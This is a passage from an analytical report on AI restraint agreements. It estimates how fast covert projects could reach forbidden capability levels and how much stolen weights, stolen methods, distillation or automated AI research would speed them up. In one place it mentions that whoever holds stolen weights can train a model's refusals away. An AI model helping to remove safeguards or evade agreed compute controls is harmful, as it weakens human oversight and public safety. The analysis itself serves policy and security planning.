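| 100,000 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 290,000 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 660,000 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
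| 1.6 million | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Assuming the highest published rate of progress instead of the lowest shortens the example project's breakout time by about four years, while having sixteen times as many chips shortens it by two and a half.

A covert project might not keep up with even the lowest published rate. Those estimates describe an industry with most of the world's AI chips and thousands of researchers who read one another's papers. An agreement that restricted research would remove much of this. Barnett notes that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. If the agreement and the project's isolation together cut the yearly gain to 1.5, the example project would need almost 16 years.

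Breakout time also depends on the type of algorithmic progress. A commenter in a web forum discussion of *AI 2040* estimated, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a project with few chips would gain much less from new ideas than the industry does.

Progress may also be faster than past rates suggest, because AI models already help to improve algorithms. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #193* that Anthropic had warned, in documents filed for its stock market listing, that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

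Over time, these gains would defeat even the MIRI draft's limits on chips. The draft would leave at most 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored in one place. With a threefold gain each year, that many chips could reach the example's forbidden level in a little over 14 years. Barnett concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. Barnett also warns that progress in distributed training could weaken limits based on cluster size.

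### The case for a two-to-three-year target

The September 2026 proposal sets a two-to-three-year minimum for breakout time to give confidence that the true figure is at least one year, so that slow institutions have time to react. It describes the choice of one year as somewhat arbitrary, and mentions that the leaders of many organisations meet only once a year.

The other one or two years are a safety margin. Because each AI model helps to build the next, estimates of breakout time are much less certain for AI than for uranium. Too small a margin would also do much more harm than too large a one. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months.

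In both cases the estimate is three times too long. With a two-year target, the same error would leave only eight months, so the argument supports the upper end of the range. Even a three-year target may be too short. With a threefold yearly gain and 100,000 chips, the estimate is 6.4 years. If the project really had 1.6 million chips and a sixtyfold gain, it could finish in about 1.4 years by waiting and then training for only the last three months. The estimate would then be more than four times too long, even if the parties had made no mistake about the forbidden level. To be sure of one year despite an error that large, they would need an estimate of nearly five years.

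That case assumes both inputs are wrong in the same direction by the full width of the published ranges, which is unlikely. But fourfold disagreements do occur, as in 2009 over Iran's Fordow plant.

The proposal's author also doubts that a pause at today's level would meet the target, because the leading companies may be only one to two years from AI that improves itself without human help. The author would therefore delete at least GPT-6 and version 5.1 of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, which were among the strongest models at the time. That estimate, however, is for companies with enormous numbers of chips. By the formula, a project with a tenth as many chips as a leading company needs about 2.1 years longer at a threefold yearly gain. Its breakout time would be roughly three to four years, which meets the target even if no models are deleted. This result depends on strict chip limits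 and on research not speeding up as the models improve, but the author expects research to speed up.

To illustrate how a better model can make up for fewer chips, the author suggests that a pause with GPT-6 and some number of chips might have the same breakout time as a pause with the older Claude Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. At a threefold yearly gain, having GPT-6 instead of Fable 5.0 would then save a project about seven and a half months.

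### Why Plan A's covert project takes over ten years

In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal. With the deal, the controls are in place by about 2030, and a covert project with hidden chips doesn't reach superintelligence until 2043 or 2044. One reader asked why the project should take more than ten years to do what an open race would have done in about one. The plan also makes nearly all AI research public, so the covert project could read it.

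One of the planners replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 would be used for AI research and development. The covert project would have 500,000, or about 0.5% of the amount used for that research.

That explains much of the delay but probably not all of it. As a rough guide, suppose the last year of the race takes one year of work by 100 million chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the covert project makes up a two-hundredfold shortage in 4.8 years and finishes its run a year later, in about 2036. To delay it until 2043, the yearly gain has to fall to about 1.55. If the racers' own algorithms also improve threefold during that last year, the figure rises only to about 1.7. Plan A's answer therefore also requires algorithms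 to improve each year by little more than half the historical factor, for more than a decade, while the research is public.

The planners want stronger models to come mainly from more chips, and they would hold back research into better algorithms, because covert projects can use a published algorithm but not the chips in a guarded data centre. The main dispute is over how well this would work. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that as long as researchers can communicate freely, someone will probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and proposed making it a crime to spread such knowledge. A defender of the plan answered that restricting speech would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

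Another commenter would do the reverse of the plan, tightly restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve, though more slowly for lack of computing power. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. There would be fewer chips to hide, and officials can count chips more easily than ideas. But the Plan A team concentrates on algorithms because, under the formula, cutting a covert project's chips by a factor of ten adds only 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and less if progress is faster.

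The shortage of chips isn't a physical barrier to a covert project either. By one estimate, simulating a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, which a single H100 can perform. A project with 500,000 H100s could therefore perform enough operations to simulate half a million brains. It would still lack an algorithm that uses those operations as well as a brain does, and nobody knows how many years of research it would take to find one. Larsen acknowledges that members of the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about them.

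The baffled reader also asked why a covert project would have to build its own AI from scratch. By the late 2030s, Plan A's world would be full of AI models as capable as the best human experts, so the project could start from one of those and do only the remaining development. Under the plan, people everywhere could use these models, but the weights would stay inside guarded data centres, so a covert project would have to repeat the work unless it could get a copy.

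## Measuring stolen weights as a head start in effective compute

A covert project with a copy of the best permitted model could skip the training that produced it. One way to measure this head start is by the time the project's own chips would have needed for the same training. That time ranges from a few hours to almost two thousand years, depending on how many chips the project has and how far past the stolen model it wants to go.

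### What the weights do and don't give

A thief can run the model straight away. Barnett writes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and that the weights of a top public model take up around one terabyte. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size would just fit.

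A thief can also train the model further. Developers teach their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, but Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that whoever holds the weights can train those refusals away. Longer training could add new skills.

The thief can also use the stolen model to generate training data for other models. It can write millions of worked solutions, with no company limiting the number of questions or noticing a pattern in them. The thief also sees the probability the model assigns to every next word fragment. A second model can learn more from these probabilities than from the text alone, and companies usually hide most of them from customers.

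But the weights don't include the training code, the training data or the records of failed experiments. They show the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how those layers connect, and Banerjee thinks they reveal little else about how the developer built it. One exception would be a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because it might reveal trade secrets when prompted. A commenter on Banerjee's post doubted that today's models were trained on such documents. Banerjee also remarks that anyone able to copy the weights has probably taken many of the trade secrets too.

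The thief also gets no chips. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. A covert project has no customers to serve, but it needs chips for any further training, so the value of the theft depends on how many chips it already has.

### From FLOP to months

The conversion is a single division:

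time saved (in years) = effective compute of the stolen model ÷ effective compute the thief can produce in a year

Both quantities have to use the same reference date for algorithms. The example project produces 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in its first year, so a stolen model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP saves it about 4.8 months of work. If the project's algorithms become three times as efficient, its chips can do the same work in 1.6 months, so the head start in months shrinks as its algorithms improve.

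The example's permitted level of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about the size of the training run for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Epoch AI has listed that run as the largest known, but OpenAI has since passed it. According to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'Ai?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September. By comparison, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19 in 2018, less than a fifty-millionth of the GPT-6 Astra figure (Bhatia, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, 2026).

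When a developer doesn't publish the size of a training run, Epoch AI can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. Public statements allow a rough check of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's Blackwell model, each roughly as fast as 2.5 H100s. At 40% of top speed, 100,000 of them perform 10^20 operations a second and need 10^7 seconds, or just under four months, to reach 10^27 operations. That is a believable length for a training run, so the estimate seems about right.

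Other companies may have used slightly more compute, and one forum writer guesses that Anthropic's largest run took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Either way, a cap of 5 × 10^26 is now about half the size of the largest runs, so the agreement in the example would limit training to somewhat below the level of today's best models. The September 2026 proposal would do the same by deleting GPT-6.

The example project is small by current standards. Its 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since.

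### Three cases

A group with only 16 H100s running at half of top speed can perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second. Training a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take the group 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years. At the 40% of top speed assumed for the example project, it would take almost 2,500 years.

Nobody would start such a run, because waiting for better algorithms would let a group finish far sooner. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning to estimate the longest run worth doing, based on how fast algorithms and chips improve and budgets grow. If the group could adopt new algorithms that tripled its efficiency each year, the formula for breakout time gives a wait of 6.9 years followed by a one-year run. The theft therefore saves about eight years of calendar time, which is still longer than the example project's entire breakout time of 6.4 years.

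The group could do little to make the stolen model stronger. In a year, its chips perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, or 0.05% of what the developer used for training. That might still be enough to do harm if the permitted model is already close to a forbidden capability, such as helping with a biological attack, and only its safeguards prevent that use.

Now suppose the example project steals the same model, and the forbidden capability requires 10^27 FLOP, twice the permitted level. The stolen model gives the project half the work it needs, which cuts its training time from about 9.5 months to 4.8. But training GPT-6 Astra took about 10^27 FLOP, so an agreement with this forbidden level would outlaw a model on sale today.

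With the forbidden level at 5 × 10^29 FLOP, as in the previous section, the stolen model supplies 0.1% of the effective compute required. Dividing by the project's first-year output still gives 4.8 months, but these months don't come off the breakout time. The project would spend more than five years waiting for better algorithms anyway, and could train its own model of the permitted level in the meantime. To find the real saving, subtract the stolen model's effective compute S from the requirement E and apply the breakout formula to what is left. The difference is

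time saved = ln(E ÷ (E − S)) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At a threefold gain, the theft saves eight hours out of 6.4 years.

In the table, the saving disappears quickly as the margin grows. The first row uses simple division because the project can start its run immediately, and the other rows use the formula.

| Forbidden level (FLOP) | Multiple of permitted level | Example project's breakout time without theft | Time saved by theft |
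|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2 | 9.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 5 × 10^27 | 10 | 2.3 years | 35 days |
| 5 × 10^28 | 100 | 4.3 years | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^29 | 1,000 | 6.4 years | 8 hours |

The compute saved by stealing weights matters most when the thief has few chips and the agreement has a small margin. Uranium at the Iran deal's limit already contained 59% of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. A permitted AI model would contain the same share of the work only if the forbidden capability required 1.7 times as much effective compute as the model. With a margin of a hundredfold or more, stolen weights are closer to natural uranium than to enriched uranium.

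### What a thief could get without stealing

These figures are too high for a project that already has a good model. The stolen model should be compared with the best one the project could otherwise get, which may be a public one. The September 2026 proposal's estimate implies a lag of six to eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With a threefold annual gain from algorithms, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. A model six months behind therefore has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute, and one eight months behind has about a sixth.

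If the example project could build on such a model, it would need 8.3 to 8.7 months to reach a forbidden level of 10^27 FLOP. The theft would then save it 3.5 to 4 months instead of 4.8. Banerjee argues that frontier weights aren't worth much if public models are only a couple of months behind. With a two-month lag, the project's saving would fall to about 1.7 months, but the lag in the September estimate is at least six months.

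Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is another way for a project to catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It says they get "near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost". It also cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who said Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid investing in their own data.

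Anthropic has a reason to stress the problem, because it sells the models it says others are copying and the paper argues for tighter export controls. But the arithmetic supports the claim that copying takes little compute. Suppose a project already has a model with 100 billion weights and trains it on 100 billion tokens from a stronger one. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, this takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which the example project could do in 25 minutes.

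Most of the compute used in distillation goes into training the student model. Anthropic says that laboratories still need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, and uses this as one of its arguments for stricter chip controls. A project that starts from a public model needs much less compute, though it must still experiment to find out which questions and answers are worth using.

Distillation is only a partial substitute for theft. It doesn't work on a model the developer keeps for internal use, and the developer of a released model can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning. The copy also tends to be weaker than the original. If it is six months behind, it is worth about as much as a public model with the same lag. But an agreement that lets people everywhere use the permitted models, as Plan A would, leaves distillation possible even if nobody steals weights.

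### Stealing the methods instead

A spy inside an AI company might steal its training methods instead of its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines this kind of theft. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights can improve the main training run, the cheaper training rounds that follow it, or the way a finished model runs. The report draws on a literature review and the judgments of 20 experts.

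The authors argue that stolen weights give a thief a capability that is usable immediately, without further research. A stolen insight gives what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to each new generation of models. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made every later language model much more useful.

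However, an insight is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, unless the thief can sell it to someone who has them. It may also lose its value within weeks if others make the same discovery. RAND also notes that stealing weights overlaps with stealing insights, since weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

They don't try to measure how much either kind of theft helps, but the breakout formula allows a rough comparison. Suppose a thief's methods are one year behind the leader's, so its chips produce a third as much effective compute. Stealing the leader's methods closes that gap, and stealing the weights gives the thief a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. From then on, the thief's methods improve threefold a year in every case. The table shows how many years the thief needs to reach each target.

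| Thief and target | Nothing stolen | Weights | Methods | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example project, 10^27 FLOP | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Example project, 5 × 10^29 FLOP | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 16 H100s, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.9 | 0 | 7.9 | 0 |

At both forbidden levels, the methods save the example project more time than the weights do. They save it one year, which is how far behind it was. The small group also gains a year from the methods but would still need almost eight more, whereas the weights take it to its target immediately.

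The value of a theft thus depends as much on the thief's starting position as on what it steals. A well-equipped government laboratory with outdated methods should gain more from the leader's research than from its model, while a small group with few chips should gain more from the model. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of the methods, because it assumes that the thief can obtain all of them and use them on the first day, when some of the knowledge exists only in researchers' heads.

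Methods are also harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and conversations. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. Under Plan A, nearly all research would be public, so the weights would be the main thing left to steal.

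### Where the measure breaks down

The calculations so far assume that a thief can continue training a stolen model as if the original run had never stopped. That is roughly true for a small increase in compute. With twice the compute for a run, developers usually enlarge both the model and its training text, each by a factor of about 1.4. A thief who keeps the stolen model at its original size must use twice the text instead, which is somewhat less efficient but still works.

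For a thousandfold increase in training compute, developers would want a model about 32 times as large, trained on about 32 times as much text. Keeping the original size would require a thousand times as much text, which is infeasible. The project would instead train a larger model from scratch and lose even the eight hours that the theft appeared to save, though it could still use the stolen model to write training data for the new one. The measure is therefore most accurate when the margin is small, which is also when the theft saves enough time to matter.

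FLOP have also become a worse guide to what a model can do. Post-training, the rounds of training that follow the main run on text, takes up a growing share of the work, and a relatively small amount of compute spent on it can improve a model a great deal. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5, and correctly expected the company to use more again for GPT-6. In its announcement of that model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, alongside the main run.

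A thief who copies the finished weights also gets the benefit of the post-training, so the FLOP total may understate the model's value. Improving the model further this way is harder, because the thief doesn't have the developer's tasks or the programs that grade them. But some post-training techniques are cheap and public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to strengthen models they could never have trained, so a group with 16 chips may be able to do more with stolen weights than its 0.05% suggests.

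The usual figures also cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final run of DeepSeek-V3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025.

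A thief gets the result of those experiments without repeating them. If the example project would otherwise have used as much compute on experiments as on training its own model at the permitted level, the theft would save it 9.5 months in the small-margin case instead of 4.8. With the largest margin, counting the experiments makes little difference, because the project could run them too during its years of waiting. The project would also need new experiments to get past the stolen model, and the weights would be of limited help with those.

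The conversion is least informative for a thief with plenty of chips and a weak model. A company with a million H100-equivalents could perform 5 × 10^26 operations in about two weeks, so by the conversion, stealing a model trained with that much compute would save it only two weeks. But if its best model is eight months behind the leader's because it lacks the leader's methods, data or experienced staff, more computing time wouldn't supply them. The stolen weights would immediately give it a model as good as the leader's, which it might otherwise have needed eight months to build.

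How much this gain shortens the company's breakout time depends on what the company can do next. If it can build on the stolen model with its own methods, it may save most of the eight months. If it first has to learn how the leader trained the model, the saving could be close to the two weeks in the calculation. Adding the two figures would double-count, because training a model as good as the leader's is already part of catching up. The company would lose less time on the missing methods if the stolen model could help work them out.

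## How a stolen model that can do AI research shortens breakout

If a stolen model can do AI research, a covert project can use it to find better algorithms, including some it failed to steal. In the breakout formula, this raises g, the factor by which algorithms improve each year. When the margin is large, a higher g can shorten breakout by years, while the training compute stored in the weights shortens it by only hours.

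### The research loop

AI researchers propose a change to the way a model learns, write the code for it, train small models to test it and study the results. A project with a stolen model can put thousands of copies to work on these tasks. If they find an algorithm that gets the same result with half the arithmetic, the project's effective compute doubles without any new chips. The project can then run more copies or train a better model to replace them, and either may bring the next improvement sooner. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, call it an intelligence explosion if AI progress keeps speeding up in this way.

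Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows the loop down. Davidson, of the research group Forethought, therefore asks how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose yearly research effort grows in step with software efficiency, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of the AI. If the answer is one, every doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If it is two, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and if it is one half, each takes twice as long. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI has automated AI research, the loop could overcome the diminishing returns.

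The example project has plenty of time to run such a loop. In the basic formula, its chips sit idle for years while it waits for better algorithms, so running copies of a stolen model on them wouldn't delay the final training run.

### How many copies the project could run

Assume that the stolen model's weights take up one terabyte, so the model fits on 16 H100s with about 280 gigabytes of memory to spare. The project's chips make up 6,250 groups of 16. Each group can run many copies at once, because the chips can apply the same stored weights to many separate streams of text. If every stream needs 5.6 gigabytes for its work in progress, a group can run 50 copies. If the project uses half its groups for copies and keeps the rest for experiments, it can run

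3,125 × 50 ≈ 156,000 copies

Memory limits this number, not arithmetic speed. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each word fragment, and each copy writes 50 fragments a second. At two operations per weight, 50 copies need 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about 3% of the group's top speed.

The copies can work around the clock, so together they work about 470,000 eight-hour days every day. OpenAI's agents averaged 5.7 of these working days per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would use 5,700 a day, so the example project could use about 80 times as much AI labour as that laboratory.

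The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because it depends on the model's size and how much memory each copy needs. It is also a poor guide to the value of the work. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, and a thousand of them may propose the same idea. The copies would also have to share the other 50,000 chips for experiments, about a third of a chip each.

### Faster research in the breakout formula

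The example's forbidden level is 396 times what the project's chips can produce in a year with the algorithms available on the first day. The breakout time for three values of g is therefore

g = 3: ln(396) ÷ ln(3) + 1 ≈ 6.4 years

g = 10: ln(396) ÷ ln(10) + 1 ≈ 3.6 years

g = 30: ln(396) ÷ ln(30) + 1 ≈ 2.8 years

If the project started its final run later and made it shorter, it would need about 3.4 years at a tenfold gain and 2.4 years at a thirtyfold gain.

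The table compares these savings with the training compute that the same theft saves.

| Forbidden level, as a multiple of the permitted level | Saved in training compute | Saved if g rises from 3 to 10 | Saved if g rises from 3 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 days | 8 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 3 days | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |

If negotiators widen the margin to protect against theft, the stolen model's stored training compute loses most of its value to the project, but its research ability becomes more valuable because the project has more years to use it. The wider margin still lengthens breakout time overall. At a tenfold gain, the project needs 1.6 years to reach ten times the permitted level and 3.6 years to reach a thousand times that level.

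The yearly gain would take time to reach 10 after the theft. If it were 3 in the first year and then doubled every year, the project would need about 4.2 years. But the theft could save more time for a project that would otherwise fall behind the industry. At a yearly gain of 1.5, which is plausible for an isolated team under an agreement that restricts research, the example project needs almost 16 years. A stolen model that only raised the yearly gain back to 3 would save it more than nine years.

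### How much current models speed up research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much coding agents help its researchers and where they struggle. In October, the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code to run and serve finished models.

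These rates cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from choosing more suitable tasks. In a September report under the same title, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The Rundown AI notes that researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgment. The researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

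The change from March to October gives a rough idea of what a theft would add, because the best public models are an estimated six to eight months behind the leading private ones. If public models follow the same path, a project that relied on one in October would have had agents that could do about 23% of the shorter tasks. Stealing the leading model would have raised that to 46%. The stolen model's agents would still have needed people to choose the work and correct mistakes, and a covert project may have few people who can do this.

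Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI leads, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes as one of three things that laboratories should report. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Its Claude model then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the work on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it did most of it from a broad instruction while people supervised. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

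When a company's model rates its own importance, the result is weak evidence, but a rise this large is hard to dismiss. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not imply a large speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast, so most of the speed-up would come when AI learns to do the last few tasks.

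The most direct outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

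The 1.9-fold speed-up can be roughly converted into a value of g, the yearly gain from algorithms. At the growth rates in the previous section, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and training compute contributes a factor of five. If benchmark scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, scores that rise 1.9 times as fast imply that effective compute grows by a factor of 15^1.9, or about 172, a year. If training compute still contributes a factor of five, g is about 34. METR also estimated the speed-up using models from all developers and got only 1.4, which the same conversion turns into a g of about 9.

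The two results are close to the 10 and 30 used above, so those values are at least reasonable to test. But the conversion magnifies any error in the estimated speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3, which would give yearly gains of about 7 or 675, respectively. The benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work. Readers also can't check the central finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

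Other measurements conflict. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That improvement in the models need not mean that AI was doing the research.

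An agreement signed later would probably permit more capable models. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

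### The dispute over chips and experiments

The measurements come from companies with enormous numbers of chips. Whether a thief could get the same benefit depends on how much a shortage of chips limits AI research, which is disputed. Sceptics say that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so beyond some point extra researchers can only wait for chips to become free.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem. Let K be the chips available for research and L the research labour, and set both to 1 for a laboratory today. With equal weights, the pace of progress is

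pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1÷ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace chips. If it is negative, each input limits what the other can do. As L grows without end, the pace approaches a ceiling of

K × 2^(−1÷ρ)

In an article quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. It instead used a value of about −0.4, implied by one study of American manufacturing. At that value, research could proceed at most about six times today's pace, however many AI researchers a laboratory has. Epoch AI concluded that a feedback loop driven by software alone would die out before efficiency improved tenfold.

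Forethought thinks the factory figures are a poor guide. Economists typically measured them where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Over the long run, businesses also find ways to use whatever they have plenty of. AI researchers with few chips, for example, could design better experiments, stop failing ones early or try ideas that need little testing.

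Forethought also replies that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the computation each one takes. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computation to train, the same chips can test twice as many. Forethought also has evidence against the possible objection that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter. Over the past decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so laboratories could run fewer tests near full size, yet algorithms kept improving.

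Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, and at 0 there is no ceiling. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that automated research could multiply effective compute by 100,000 within a year without new hardware. The example project needs only a 396-fold increase and has several years to achieve it, so the loop could fall far short of an explosion and still invalidate the breakout estimate.

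More recently, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* described the evidence for a compute bottleneck as suggestive but "shaky", and said automated researchers might overcome the bottleneck. It focuses mainly on innovations that depend on scale, which help large training runs much more than small ones. If most progress comes from such innovations, a laboratory cannot improve its algorithms quickly without also enlarging its training runs.

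A lack of data could also limit a covert project, which cannot easily collect new text or recordings from millions of users. Forethought replies that better software, by definition, needs less data as well as less compute to reach the same ability. This reply is only partly convincing, because the project's researchers might not be able to find such software with the data they have.

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In its September report, OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. In its November survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep their coding agents. Taken literally, this means a percentage cut in compute hurts about 1.4 times as much as the same cut in staff. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found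 no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

### What the dispute means for a thief

The ceiling rises with the number of chips, so it is much lower for a covert project. The example assumes that a leading company has a million H100-equivalents and that its own research makes algorithms three times as efficient each year. The example project has a tenth as many chips. The table gives the fastest pace each could reach with unlimited AI researchers, where 1 is the company's pace today. Doubling the pace squares the yearly gain, so a pace of 2 means a ninefold gain.

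| ρ | Company's top pace | Project's top pace | Project's highest yearly gain | Project's shortest breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 10.6 years |
| −0.3 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6.4 years |
| −0.2 | 32 | 3.2 | 34 | 2.7 years |

With Epoch AI's manufacturing figure, even unlimited AI researchers couldn't make the project's algorithms improve as fast as the company's do today. With a value of −0.3, they would just match the company's current pace. Forethought considers any value below −0.3 implausible, because it would mean a company with unlimited superhuman researchers could not work even ten times as fast as it does now. If Forethought is right, a thief with a tenth of a leading company's chips could match or beat the threefold gain behind the 6.4-year estimate, provided it had enough capable copies of the stolen model.

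Theft can still greatly shorten breakout if the sceptics are right. The 6.4-year estimate assumes that the project gets a threefold gain from a source such as published papers. With no outside ideas and only a tenth of the company's staff and chips, the project would have a pace of 0.1 under the formula and a breakout time of about 55 years. Replacing the missing staff with copies of a stolen model would then cut the time to as little as 10.6 years, even at −0.4.

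The table holds the chips fixed, which seems too strict given Forethought's point that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. A tenfold improvement in algorithms, which takes about two years at a threefold yearly gain, would let the project run as many experiments of a given kind as the company can today. The extra small experiments would help much less if Epoch AI is right that the most valuable ideas work only at large scale. The table may also be too generous, because the threefold historical gain came from the whole industry, and a covert project's chips are a far smaller fraction of the industry's total than of one company's.

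A group with 16 H100s would gain almost nothing from using a stolen model to do AI research. One copy of the weights would fill its chips, leaving no room for experiments. Even at −0.2, its top pace would be 0.0005, which is effectively no progress. It would have to wait for others to do the research.

### A scenario from 2024

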